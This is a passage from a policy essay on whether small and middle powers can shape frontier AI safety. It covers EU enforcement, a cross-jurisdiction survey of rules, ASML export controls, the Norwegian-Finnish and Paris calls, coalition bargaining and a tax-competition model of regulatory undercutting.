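$$\frac{500}{1500} = \frac{1}{3}.$$

Excluding the developer from the EU would be a stronger threat, because it would cost the developer $2.1 billion a year. But the Commission would be reluctant to do this, because every European hospital and company that uses the model would lose access to it.

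In November, several groups published an open letter asking EU leaders to use all of these powers, including fines and removal from the market. The groups included the Future Society, a policy organization, and Pour Demain, a Swiss think tank. The letter also points out that the strictest duties depend on what developers report about themselves. It asks the EU to build the capacity to check how much compute developers use and how their models perform in tests, but a unit of 36 people could not do much of this checking.

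### Rules in twenty jurisdictions

Schwab and colleagues have made the most detailed survey of what governments without a frontier developer have enacted. They read the laws, guidance, strategies and draft bills of nineteen countries and the EU as of 30 July 2026. They found 101 relevant documents and divided them into 382 provisions, each roughly one section of a document, covering four areas.

| Area | Main findings |
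|---|---|
| Assessing serious risks | Sixteen jurisdictions have provisions, but fewer than a quarter of these require the assessor to share the result with a named authority |
| Testing and checking | Sixteen jurisdictions have 136 provisions between them; six are binding, and 90 provide for self-assessment |
| Prohibitions and detecting breaches | Of 127 prohibitions, 90 concern a use of AI and 24 an ability; 56 percent include no way to detect a breach |
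| Reporting serious incidents | Of 27 provisions, three set both a deadline and a penalty; ten jurisdictions have no reporting duty of their own |

Only 85 of the 382 provisions, or 22 percent, are in binding law. The EU has 26 of those and Brazil 18. Brazil's come from criminal law and rules for courts and elections, so they do not apply to frontier developers. Britain has 12, and none of them puts a duty on the developer of a general-purpose model.

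The paper's abstract concludes that no jurisdiction outside the EU requires developers to evaluate their models, but this is inconsistent with its detailed findings, which count Article 30 of South Korea's 2025 AI law as a binding duty on developers. Whichever is correct, South Korea has 52 million people, so its law is not evidence that small countries can shape AI development.

The small, rich countries in the survey have mostly avoided binding rules for developers. Singapore has 27 provisions in 13 documents, but its testing methods are voluntary. Israel has eight provisions, none of them binding. Switzerland has one relevant document, which contains prohibitions but nothing on testing. The United Arab Emirates has 32 provisions, including most of the survey's prohibitions on loss of control, but they are mostly in unenforceable ethical guidelines.

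Schwab and colleagues found that eleven jurisdictions have set up a body to evaluate AI, but only the EU's can act on what it finds. They also found that no jurisdiction has made anyone responsible for combining incident reports from different developers. Virkkunen described this gap in November, when she had individual reports but no overall picture.

These counts are a poor measure of how governments and companies behave. Japan has no binding provisions, but a Japanese expert told the researchers that companies understand a ministry's guidance to mean "obey". A bank in the Emirates that ignores the central bank's guidance risks losing its licence. The survey also leaves out defence and national security, where some of the strictest rules may be secret.

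The method may also favor the EU, since the researchers based their four areas partly on EU law. Because they count by section, a long document with many weak clauses scores higher than a short, strict one. They warn that the number of provisions does not measure how strong the duties are.

More importantly, a count does not show whether developers changed what they did. Britain's AI Security Institute has no legal power over developers, yet OpenAI retrained some of its filters after the institute's reports. The Commission has the strongest powers in the survey but has so far obtained only answers to its questions. It has had those powers for only a few months, so the comparison is a little unfair. Still, it suggests that skilled testers can matter more than a legal duty that nobody has the staff to enforce.

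### Leicht's case against influence from abroad

Leicht thinks market rules will not do much better when the Commission has had more time. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, he tells people who worry about AI safety to stop trying to influence American and Chinese developers from other countries. His argument has four main premises:

1. Washington will resist any foreign rule that becomes a real burden on American developers.
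2. The United Nations cannot bind a great power that does not want to be bound.
3. Foreign regulation works best when few politicians notice it, and AI now gets too much attention.
4. Advocates who try anyway lose credibility, both in America and in their own countries.

He concludes that they should help their own governments to use AI well, defend against its misuse and protect people's incomes.

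Leicht calls the safety chapter of the EU's code an effective way to apply the law, but he objects that a developer can ask the American government for help as soon as a rule becomes expensive. There is good evidence that the government would help. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital rules he thought discriminated against American companies. That December his administration barred Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner, from entering the United States because of his work on the EU's rules for online platforms.

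Despite this, the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026, and the companies answered its first requests. But answering questions costs companies little, so Leicht's prediction about costly rules remains untested. The first large fine or order to withdraw a model would test it.

American politics has also become less uniformly hostile to AI rules. In November 2026 the Democrats won both chambers of Congress, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises. The EU responded by renewing its push for a global agreement. Virkkunen has said that several American states are also investigating the AI incidents. A developer that faces similar demands from California and the EU gains less by asking the federal government to protect it from the EU. But Leicht expects that even a Democratic administration would not welcome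 European control over American companies. Trump also remains in charge of trade policy for now.

Leicht also doubts that the EU's rules add much to California's Senate Bill 53, which already makes large developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The EU's legal powers are much greater, however. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for a violation, while the EU could fine the made-up developer $1.5 billion. California also has no comparable power to inspect a model or keep it off the market. Whether the EU's extra powers are worth the political effort depends on whether the Commission ever uses them.

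Leicht's argument about the United Nations is stronger. The United States and China can each veto any binding Security Council decision, and neither has to sign a treaty. In September 2025 the Global Call for AI Red Lines asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things AI must never do. They had not done so by early December. Supporters think the proposal will be useful if a disaster makes governments want an agreement quickly, but governments would have few national laws to build on. Schwab and colleagues found one prohibition concerning chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, none on AI's ability to attack computers, and none that takes effect at a defined level of ability.

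The premise about attention is weaker. Leicht thinks the GDPR succeeded because officials had established it before its opponents organised, and that nobody can repeat this with AI. In 2026, after much lobbying, the EU did pass a law delaying its rules for high-risk uses of AI, but the same law banned AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026, and The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover. Public attention can therefore help a regulator when the harm is obvious and few companies want to defend it. No comparable group of angry voters is demanding tests for loss of control, although attacks by AI agents on real companies may create one.

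Leicht offers the least evidence for his claims about credibility. He argues that Americans increasingly associate AI safety with European regulation, and that governments distrust advocates who want to use national influence for a global cause. This is plausible, and he knows the people involved, but he cites no polls or lost votes. The American election is weak evidence against him, because voters who dislike data centres may care mainly about electricity bills. Some advocates have noticed the problem, since they argued in the November open letter that enforcing the rules would also benefit European companies.

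His advice may also matter less to governments than to campaigners, because Schwab and colleagues found that most of the twenty jurisdictions already concentrate on how people use AI, much as he recommends. Small EU members also face a less stark choice than he suggests. Denmark, for example, can lend a few skilled testers to the AI Office and still keep its own plans for hospitals and cyber defence.

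### ASML's machines

A country that controls a scarce supply can shape AI development without having a large market. The best-known case in Europe is the Netherlands, although it is too large to count as a small advanced economy. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which chip factories use to print the finest patterns on the processors that train frontier models.

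In an EUV machine, a laser hits tiny drops of molten tin about 50,000 times a second. The tin turns into plasma and gives off light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, short enough to draw lines a few thousand times thinner than a hair. Air and glass absorb this light, so the machine works in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. The German company Zeiss polishes the mirrors so precisely that their bumps are smaller than an atom.

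A competitor would have to reproduce all of this and make it run reliably day and night. ASML took about two decades to turn early research into a machine that factories could use, with money from its largest customers and parts from thousands of suppliers. The Japanese companies Nikon and Canon, once its main rivals, gave up on EUV. One machine costs around $200 million, and the newest type costs nearly twice that. China has put enormous effort into building its own EUV machine and reportedly had a prototype in 2025, but it had not yet made working chips with it.

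### How the Netherlands tightened its licences

ASML needs a licence from the Dutch government to sell EUV machines to China. The government granted one in 2018 for a sale to SMIC, China's largest chipmaker. American officials, including Secretary of State Mike Pompeo, then lobbied the Dutch for months. In 2019 the Dutch government let the licence lapse, and ASML never delivered the machine.

The controls later spread to less advanced equipment. In January 2023 the Netherlands and Japan reached an understanding with the United States, and from September 2023 ASML also needed a Dutch licence to export its better deep ultraviolet machines, an older type that can still make fairly advanced chips. At the end of 2023 the Dutch government partly revoked one of these licences, reportedly after another American request. In 2024 it took over the licensing of two older models that the United States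 had been controlling under its own law, and in 2025 it extended the controls to some measuring and inspection equipment.

The Dutch decision to block the sale of an EUV machine to China had a larger effect on frontier AI than anything the small countries in the earlier sections have done. Without EUV machines, Chinese chipmakers have had to use slower and more wasteful methods, so Chinese developers have had fewer and weaker domestic processors. The decision probably made a difference in 2019 because American officials had reportedly looked for a way to block the sale themselves and found that the machine contained too few American parts for their rules to apply. Washington has since extended those rules to some machines with any American content, so a Dutch refusal to cooperate would achieve less today.

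The effect on safety is harder to judge. The controls slowed Chinese developers and left their American rivals further ahead. This might give the Americans more time for testing, or it might only make China more determined to build its own machines. SIPRI, a Swedish research institute on arms and security, warns that controls aimed at one country for strategic advantage also make an existing shared system look less legitimate. Under that system, governments have long agreed on lists of sensitive goods that they control for every destination, to stop the spread of weapons. Safety advocates might one day need such a system for AI.

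### Whose leverage it is

The Dutch government has always said that it decides on export licences for its own security reasons, and it does have some, since advanced chips are useful in Chinese weapons. But in 2018 it approved ASML's sale to China, then changed its mind after the United States objected. If having leverage means being able to choose what to use it for, the Netherlands has shown only that it can use ASML to help Washington. There is no public evidence that it asked for safety tests, or a say over American models, in return.

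Using ASML against American developers would be much harder. The company sells to chip factories, mostly in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States. These factories make processors for Nvidia and others, which sell them to AI developers. A Dutch ban would also hurt phone makers and hospitals, and it would take a long time to affect the developers. Suppose chipmakers own 300 EUV machines and buy 50 more each year. If the Netherlands stopped all sales for a year, chipmakers would end the year with 300 machines instead of 350, about 14 percent fewer. A ban on spare parts and repairs would work faster but cause even more damage to everyone else.

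The United States could also retaliate. ASML makes its light sources at its own factory in San Diego, so Washington could cut off the supply of an essential part. In *The Awareness Gap*, Leicht mentions controls on ASML's machines as an appealing "desperation move" for countries that AI has left behind. He accepts that these countries have real leverage, but thinks they would ruin their own economies by using it.

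A dispute with China over supplies can do harm quickly. In autumn 2025 a Dutch minister issued an order giving the government control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned company in Nijmegen that makes simple chips for cars. China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factories, and carmakers warned that they would have to stop production. The minister suspended the order within two months.

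Most small countries have much less to withhold. Switzerland's VAT Group is the leading maker of vacuum valves for chip-making equipment, and a plant in northern Norway purifies quartz for the crucibles in which manufacturers melt silicon. But American and Japanese companies also make vacuum valves, and the Norwegian plant gets its quartz from North Carolina. To know whether it had any leverage, a government would have to find out how long customers could manage without its product.

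### A coalition to stop superintelligence

Some campaigners want many countries to use their markets and supplies jointly. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* sets out a plan that Leicht attributes to Conjecture, an AI company in London, and ControlAI, a campaign group. The plan's goal is to stop everyone, including the United States and China, from building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people).

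Coalition members would accept inspections of their own AI research. They would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to countries outside the agreement, and imports of AI services from those countries. If an outside country pursued more dangerous research, the members would jointly impose penalties fixed in advance, escalating from tighter controls to complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, they would treat the research as an imminent armed attack and claim a right to self-defense.

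The paper argues that middle powers have little to lose. A country that cannot build superintelligence or stop others from building it can only ally itself with a superpower and hope that the winner respects its independence, a choice the paper calls the "Vassal's Wager". The paper also predicts that the coalition will grow, because each new member puts the countries outside it at a greater disadvantage.

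By contrast, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), from the Californian research institute MIRI, sets out a plan that depends on the United States and China leading the coalition. The two proposals are meant to fit together: middle powers would apply the pressure, and the superpowers would eventually accept inspections like the ones MIRI describes.

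The middle powers' agreement would take effect once its members had 20 percent of both world GDP and world population. The EU, Canada and Australia have about a fifth of world GDP but only 6 percent of the population, so they would need India or many poorer countries to join. Norway, Switzerland, Singapore, Israel, Ireland, Denmark, Finland and New Zealand together have less than 1 percent of the population. They could help write the agreement and persuade others to join, but they could not bring it into force on their own.

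Leicht praises the plan's honesty about what it would take to stop the superpowers from outside, but thinks these requirements show that it cannot work. Members would have to risk their whole relationship with the United States, with no way to retreat if the plan began to fail. Each would also gain a great deal by leaving early. The coalition could threaten to punish members who left, but Washington could offer them chips, investment and military protection.

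The paper stresses that its plan depends on timing. Economic pressure might be enough if countries acted early. Once a superpower believed superintelligence was close and would bring it lasting dominance, it might accept even complete isolation for a while. But countries are least likely to take such large risks early, before most of their voters and ministers believe in the danger. The Netherlands gave up a sale to China because its ally, the United States, asked it to. This plan would require it to stop supplying American chipmakers, and to keep refusing while Washington offered better terms to the first country to leave the coalition.

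## Small countries acting together

Small countries lack the economic weight to threaten a superpower's developers, but their diplomats can convene talks, propose norms for other governments to consider, or lend neutrality by offering rivals a place and people that both sides trust. These roles cost little, so a government can perform them for years without having any influence.

### What would count as success

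Convening means bringing together parties who would otherwise have met later or not at all. It succeeds if the participants then do something they would not have done without the meeting, such as agreeing to warn each other about accidents. Attendance is a poor measure of success, since ministers go to many conferences.

A norm is a shared expectation about how to behave, whether or not it becomes law. A country that proposes one succeeds if other governments adopt it or companies change what they do because of it. In 2007, for example, Norway invited governments to Oslo to start negotiating a ban on cluster bombs, which scatter small explosives over a wide area. More than 100 states have joined the resulting treaty, though the United States, China and Russia have not. Even so, the last American manufacturer, Textron, stopped making the bombs in 2016, partly because political opposition made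 them hard to sell. But the United States still sent cluster shells to Ukraine in 2023.

A neutral country can host talks between rivals or supply people to check that both keep a promise. It succeeds if its help lets the rivals do something they could not have arranged directly. Austria hosts the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Austria has no special say over the inspections, and the agency could presumably have found another host. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI, but they announced no agreement. Norway and Finland belong to NATO, so they would find it hard to act as neutrals between the United States and China.

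Small states also advise each other. In 2024 Singapore and Rwanda published the *AI Playbook for Small States*, which collects governments' experience of adopting and regulating AI. A ministry with three officials working on AI could save a lot of time by using it. The playbook mainly covers how countries use and govern AI at home, so frontier models would probably change very little even if every small state followed it.

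### The Norwegian-Finnish call

A Norwegian and Finnish initiative in autumn 2026 is the main test of whether small countries can convene others and propose norms for frontier AI. In early September, researchers at Anthropic warned publicly about the speed of AI development. Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026) reported on 16 September that Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, had begun contacting leaders abroad. Støre said that if three heads of arms companies had admitted they were losing control of their products, governments would have stepped in.

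On 21 September he and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" as leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly. The text, in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), makes three demands:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and evaluation by independent experts with enough access to judge the risks.
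2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN member states should explore creating an international institution to set standards, make verification possible and bring states together when AI reaches certain levels of ability.

The 22 first signatories came from 20 countries and the European Commission, since Finland's president and prime minister both signed. Ten of the countries have fewer than ten million people: Bahrain, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Moldova, Norway and Singapore. All except Moldova are rich. The ten together have about 36 million people, fewer than Canada. Small countries started the initiative and made up half of its member countries, but most of its economic weight came from larger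 ones such as Germany, Canada, Spain and Australia.

The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign the call at its launch, according to the Hindustan Times (2026). The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) adds Japan and India to the non-signatories, and Infocom adds Italy and Poland. Switzerland, Israel and New Zealand were not on the first list of signatories either. By the end of October, more than 30 political leaders had endorsed the call, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026). It is unclear whether France was among them.

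The first demand is odd because a company can promise to test its models, but only a government can make testing mandatory. Eight of the 20 countries belong to the EU, which already requires testing for the most capable models, and Norway and Iceland adopt most EU market rules. The other ten, including Australia and the United Arab Emirates, could each pass a law requiring it. The number that do would be a good measure of whether the call has worked as a norm.

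Støre compared the proposed institution to the IAEA (News, *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development*, 2026). The comparison is useful, but it also shows how much the proposal still lacks. The United States and the Soviet Union both backed the nuclear agency when it began in 1957, and its inspectors can weigh uranium. An AI inspector might be able to count processors in a large data centre, but copying a model's weights leaves no material to measure. An AI agency without the United States and China could still agree on testing methods and collect incident reports, but it could not inspect most frontier developers.

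### Why the call did not ask for a pause

The organisers asked for better management of risks, not slower development. Infocom, citing an interview with Politico, reports that Stubb rejected a doom-laden view of AI. He worried about biological weapons made with AI's help, cyberattacks by AI agents and autonomous systems that kill, but thought the benefits could far outweigh the harms. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, gave a similar reason for signing. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* reports that he wanted Singaporeans to benefit from AI and thought safeguards needed international cooperation because the risks cross borders.

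Stubb also wanted the United States and China to join eventually. Two days before the launch, President Trump had vowed not to allow the "destruction" of the AI industry, so a call for a pause would have ruled out American support from the start. Stubb said he would prefer the institution to be a UN agency, but Enikos.gr's *AI* reports that he left its form open so that nobody would reject the idea merely because the UN was involved.

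The signatories also had no means of enforcing a pause. At a private meeting in Ottawa that June, a policy adviser said that if Canada's prime minister called for a pause, "nothing would happen" (BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*). The adviser wanted a coalition of middle powers first, so that such a statement would have some effect.

These are good reasons, but the choice meant that the governments asked for less than some of the people they wanted to regulate. The Straits Times notes that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had called for slower development in the days before the launch. A bolder text might have helped those executives defend a slowdown to their investors and to Washington. It would also have lost some of the 22 signatures, though nobody outside the negotiations can say how many.

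### What happened after the launch

Norway did more than governments usually do after signing a declaration. By 12 October it was preparing a national AI safety strategy, according to *Norge vil bidra til KI-kontroll* (Urke, 2026). On 28 October Norway and Finland hosted an online meeting of leaders from 31 countries and issued a joint statement afterwards.

At that meeting, Romania's foreign minister raised disinformation and military uses of AI as well as misuse of advanced systems, and offered his country's help in thematic groups, as Calea Europeană's *Dan Neculăescu* (2026) reports. Conveners often struggle to keep a group's scope narrow because each new participant brings its own concerns. A group that started with frontier models may end up discussing computing in general.

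On 6 November Norway's digitalisation minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, announced that the safety of frontier models would be the country's top priority when it chairs Nordic-Baltic cooperation on digital policy in 2027 (Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026)). The chair can set the agenda for eight countries with about 34 million people. All except Sweden and Lithuania were among the first signatories. The eight countries are rich, similar and used to working together, so they could realistically set up a joint team to test models in their own languages or a single office for incident reports. Either would be better than another statement. At the same meeting the ministers agreed that the region relies too heavily on a few digital suppliers, and it may be tempting to spend the year on that instead.

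Norway's agreement with Britain on testing came six days later. Britain did not sign the September call, but it will chair the G20 group of large economies in 2027. Støre had asked it to take up the subject there. Norway is not a member, so it depends on countries like Britain to raise its proposals. Britain would probably have put AI on the agenda anyway, given its own work on testing. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham promised the UN that Britain would lead work on a global agreement.

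### The Paris Call

France did more than any small country to get companies involved. On 9 November, President Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 participants, most by video, and several signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) gives the official list of six countries: France, Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway. Ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, also signed, as did four research and campaign groups. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign, although the US Treasury secretary took part in the discussion (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*).

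ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) describes the promises more fully, and they overlap a good deal with the demands made in September.

| Asked for in September | Promised in Paris |
|---|---|
| Mandatory tests before release, and access for independent evaluators | Developers will help qualified outside experts to evaluate their models, disclose known risks and build in ways to interrupt a model |
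| Common standards | A shared framework for evaluation, with non-sensitive results in a public repository |
| Shared reports of serious incidents | Stronger early warnings, including about loss of control, and confidential channels for whistleblowers |
| An international institution, for UN members to explore | A study of a possible mechanism for international cooperation |

Governments also promised to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders.

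Some evidence suggests that the September call helped. The Paris text names it as part of the groundwork, and all five foreign governments that signed in Paris had also signed in September. But the text also lists several other precedents, and the Paris meeting followed up contacts between leaders and AI companies at the G7 summit in June. Macron might well have held the meeting without Norway and Finland. The five governments may simply be the ones most willing to sign such texts.

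It is also too early to say whether the promises will change what developers do. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) found no timetable or penalties in the French government's announcement. The Paris Call sets no shared limits on risk, and CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that it has no effective means of enforcement. In Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*, Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor in Ottawa, said he agreed with the text but thought it would fail without regulators to follow it up. The public repository will be the easiest promise to check, and the critics will have been right if in a year it is still empty or contains only what companies already publish.

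Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group in Berlin, objects to the whole approach. He argues in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that a global agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on as before, and that the EU and the United States could punish them under existing laws. He is right that declarations can be an excuse for not enforcing the law. But most small countries have few such laws to enforce against a foreign developer, and Norway's diplomats cannot order the European Commission to fine one.

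### The Geneva summit

Switzerland will host the next world summit on AI in Geneva in June 2027. Such summits can produce agreements between governments and commitments from companies. At the first, in Britain in 2023, the United States and China both signed a general declaration about AI risks. In Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish how they would manage the most serious risks, and several later did. Officials had settled most of both texts before the leaders arrived.

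The preparations will matter more than the summit. Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr, in a Project Syndicate article summarised by PYMNTS, want middle powers to agree beforehand on a safety agenda with clear red lines for frontier AI. The Norwegian-Finnish group is an obvious place to draft it, and the Nordic-Baltic countries and the G20 could discuss the draft in the months before June. If drafting starts only in May, the summit will probably produce a text without any binding commitments.

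As host, Switzerland sets the agenda and decides whom to invite, but its reputation depends partly on getting the United States and China to attend. A strict red line might keep one of them away, and Switzerland would no longer look neutral if it campaigned for a rule that the United States opposed. It may be better for Norway and Finland to propose the rules and for Switzerland to host the discussions.

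The summit's neutrality would be most valuable if the superpowers needed a go-between. At present they are talking directly, and senior American and Chinese officials met on 20 September and promised further talks on AI safety. Geneva could still help if those talks broke down, or if the two governments wanted a third party to check that a promise was being kept. A successful summit might produce a channel for communicating about AI incidents that includes both superpowers and the countries their models affect.

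### Making market access conditional

LaForge and Orr also propose an agreement with more force than a declaration. Countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members would let a developer sell its models in their combined markets only if it tested them before release and accepted independent audits. These countries would also pool money for safety research, share testing facilities and run a common system for reporting incidents.

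The EU's economy is worth about $21 trillion and the other five countries' economies about $13 trillion combined, so acting together would raise the hypothetical developer's yearly profit at stake from $2.1 billion to $3.4 billion. Unless a separate version for those markets was cheaper, the group could then get the developer to adopt a worldwide safeguard costing $3 billion a year, which the EU could not do alone.

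Each member has a reason to leave, however. Suppose that the safeguard would be worth 1 percent of a year's GDP to every member, because accidents would be less likely. Suppose also that the developer withdraws its model for a few months to see whether the coalition holds, which costs each member 0.05 percent of GDP. For the coalition as a whole, the dispute costs $17 billion and the prize is worth $340 billion. Holding out is worthwhile if it raises the chance of winning by more than

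$$\frac{17}{340} = 5 \text{ percentage points}.$$

A small country with a GDP of $500 billion would pay $250 million for a prize worth $5 billion to it, so it needs the same 5-percentage-point increase in the chance of winning to break even. But the other members would be almost as strong without it. If its own membership raises the chance by only one point, staying is worth $50 million and costs $250 million. It does better by leaving, keeping the model and hoping the others win, since a worldwide safeguard would protect it too. Every other small member can make the same calculation.

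The coalition could reduce this problem by offering benefits only to members, such as detailed test results or time on shared computers. In the example, those benefits would have to be worth more than $200 million to the small country. Each member could also put the conditions into law, so that leaving would require a vote in parliament. If the agreement started only when enough countries had joined, no country would have to pay alone at the beginning, but members could still leave later.

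A coalition would find it easier still to start with small demands. Some developers already promised in Paris to accept outside evaluation, and no developer would give up $3.4 billion to avoid an ordinary test. The coalition could make those promises binding and extend them to Google and Meta, and its members would have little reason to leave because there would be no long dispute. The difficult case is when a model that is ready to sell does badly on a test and the coalition asks the company to hold it back.

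So far, the proposed members have shown little interest in even the easy version. Of the five countries outside the EU that LaForge and Orr suggest, only South Africa was among the first signatories of the September call, which contained no commitments. Japan joined the discussion in Paris, but its prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, emphasised that countries could take different approaches to monitoring models. Global News lists Japan as a signatory of the Paris Call, but the official list does not.

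Washington would probably resist too, as Leicht expects it to resist any costly foreign rule. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) considers how Washington might react to an independent effort by middle powers. It could attach conditions to licences for advanced chips, tighten the terms of cloud contracts, threaten tariffs on semiconductors or use its military alliances to discourage members. Each measure would raise the cost of membership well above the 0.05 percent in the example.

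### Kazakhstan and the two blocs

The United States and China are building their own groups. The US-led Pax Silica aims to secure the supply of everything AI needs, from minerals to chips and models. It had 24 signatories by September 2026, including Japan, South Korea and the EU. China launched the World AI Cooperation Organisation in July with 29 founding members, including Russia and Pakistan, and presents it as a more open way to set standards and share technology.

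Washington does not want members of Pax Silica to join competing initiatives. In August, Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter that described Pax Silica as a commitment members could not combine with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with America's. Reuters could not establish whether the department sent the letter. According to Business Standard, the department has since said publicly that countries cannot be trusted partners in Pax Silica while participating substantially in a competing vision. Brookings points out that the draft never names China. Its wording could therefore also cover a coalition of middle powers that wanted to set conditions for American models.

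Kazakhstan's AI minister went to Washington in June to join Pax Silica, and three weeks later he signed in Shanghai to make Kazakhstan a founding member of the Chinese organisation. In September its president also signed the Norwegian-Finnish call. With about 21 million people, Kazakhstan is not a small country, but small countries face the same pressures. Singapore, where Anthropic is setting up an office, is considering joining the Chinese organisation.

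Optimists can point to Kazakhstan as evidence that the blocs are not yet closed. Kyle Chan of Brookings calls such countries "swing countries" and thinks China's need for partners gives them some power. Kazakhstan also has minerals and cheap electricity that both sides want. Because Kazakhstan sits in both groups, it could in principle ask each to accept the same incident reports or safety tests, which Norway cannot do.

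But Kazakhstan seems to have used its position mainly to attract investment. It has a deal involving Nvidia, worth up to $10 billion, for a "data centre valley", and local officials say Chinese direct investment reached a record $2.8 billion in 2025. Its economy is worth roughly $300 billion, so the hypothetical developer would lose only $30 million a year by leaving. If Kazakhstan joined the market-access coalition and barred an untested American model, it would risk a project worth up to about 3 percent of its GDP to add less than 1 percent to the coalition's bargaining power. Dana Masalimova, a former Kazakh diplomat, already describes the country's position as "very precarious".

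The September call avoided this problem because Kazakhstan gave up nothing by signing it. To keep such members, a coalition would have to apply the same conditions to American and Chinese models, so that joining did not mean taking a side. It would then need to be ready for both superpowers to object at once.

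## Whether competitiveness policy works against safety

On 2 December 2026 Alexander Stubb, the Finnish president who had helped launch the September call for control of frontier AI, signed a declaration in Paris about catching up with the United States and China. Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, signed both texts. Leaders of six European countries and the heads of eight companies, including ASML and the French developer Mistral, signed the Paris declaration, according to CursDeGuvernare's *8 companii europene din Franța, Germania și Țările de Jos*. The signatories want Europe to have its own giant cloud computing company, a chip design centre and cutting-edge AI models, as ABC Color's *Europa se fija 5 proyectos de acelerón tecnológico* (2026) reports.

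The companies asked for lighter European regulation rather than subsidies, according to IO+'s *ASML, Airbus and Siemens launch European tech coalition* (2026). Lighter regulation doesn't have to mean lighter safety tests for frontier models, but many people who worry about AI expect that it eventually will.

### The argument for a conflict

Their argument has four premises:

1. Governments want AI companies, for the jobs, tax revenue and skills they bring.
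2. These companies avoid places where safety duties are expensive.
3. A small country gains more than a large one by offering lighter duties than its neighbours.
4. If lighter duties lead to a worldwide disaster, a small country bears little of the total harm.

If all four premises are true, small countries will undercut their neighbours, and the neighbours may loosen their own rules in response. Private investors create a similar problem when they profit from a developer's risks while outsiders bear most of the harm. The premise about size comes from the economics of tax. It is the least obvious of the four, because one might expect a small country to have little to offer.

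### Why a small country gains by undercutting

*Jeux Sans Frontieres* (Kanbur and Keen, 1993) models two countries of different size that tax the same product. Shoppers live along a line that crosses the border. Each buys one unit, and buys it abroad if the lower tax there saves more than the trip costs. Each government sets its tax to raise as much revenue as possible. When it cuts its tax, it loses revenue on residents who would have bought at home anyway, but gains foreign shoppers. The smaller country has fewer residents to lose revenue on and more foreigners to attract, so it sets the lower tax.

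Let $\delta$ be the cost of travelling the length of one country and back, and let $\theta$ be the small country's population divided by the large one's. Verdonck (2004), in *A Note on Kanbur and Keen*, gives the taxes the two governments end up choosing:

$$t_{\text{small}} = \frac{\delta(1 + 2\theta)}{3}, \qquad t_{\text{large}} = \frac{\delta(2 + \theta)}{3}$$

If the small country has a tenth of the large one's population, it charges $0.4\delta$ and the large one charges $0.7\delta$. Foreign shoppers then pay three quarters of the small country's revenue. The small country raises $1.6\delta$ per resident, while the large one raises $0.49\delta$. Two countries of equal size would each raise $\delta$ per resident.

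The same reasoning applies to safety rules. Suppose each unit of AI activity is worth 1 to its host country under strict rules but 0.9 under lax ones, because some of the damage from careless work happens there.

| | Units before | Units attracted by lax rules | Value before | Value after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small country | 4 | 5 | 4 | 9 × 0.9 = 8.1 |
| Large country | 100 | 2 | 100 | 102 × 0.9 = 91.8 |

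The small country doubles its gains from AI, while the large one loses by doing the same thing. A country that starts with $b$ units and attracts $m$ more comes out ahead if

$$0.9(b + m) > b, \quad \text{that is, if } m > \frac{b}{9}.$$

The small country has to attract only about half a unit to benefit. The large one has to attract more than eleven.

The world loses even before anyone counts accidents abroad, since nine units that were worth 9 under strict rules are now worth 8.1. Now suppose that each unit under lax rules also does expected harm $h$ to the world, and that the small country bears 0.4 percent of it, roughly the made-up country's share of world GDP. Undercutting gains the country 4.1 and costs it $0.004 \times 9h$, so it stops being worthwhile only when

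$$h > \frac{4.1}{0.036} \approx 114.$$

A government that counted only national gains and losses would therefore tolerate activity that did a hundred times more harm than good. This would be a strange way to protect its own people, because the country's share of the harm is small only because it has few residents, and each resident is as exposed to a worldwide disaster as anyone else.

Kanbur and Keen also found that the small country would lose from any common tax between the two rates, so it would refuse one. But both countries would gain from a minimum tax in that range. With a minimum of $0.5\delta$ in the example, the large country can raise its own tax to $0.75\delta$ without losing too many shoppers. Revenue per resident rises from $1.6\delta$ to $1.75\delta$ in the small country and from $0.49\delta$ to about $0.56\delta$ in the large one. A shared minimum for AI safety may therefore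 be easier to agree on than identical rules.

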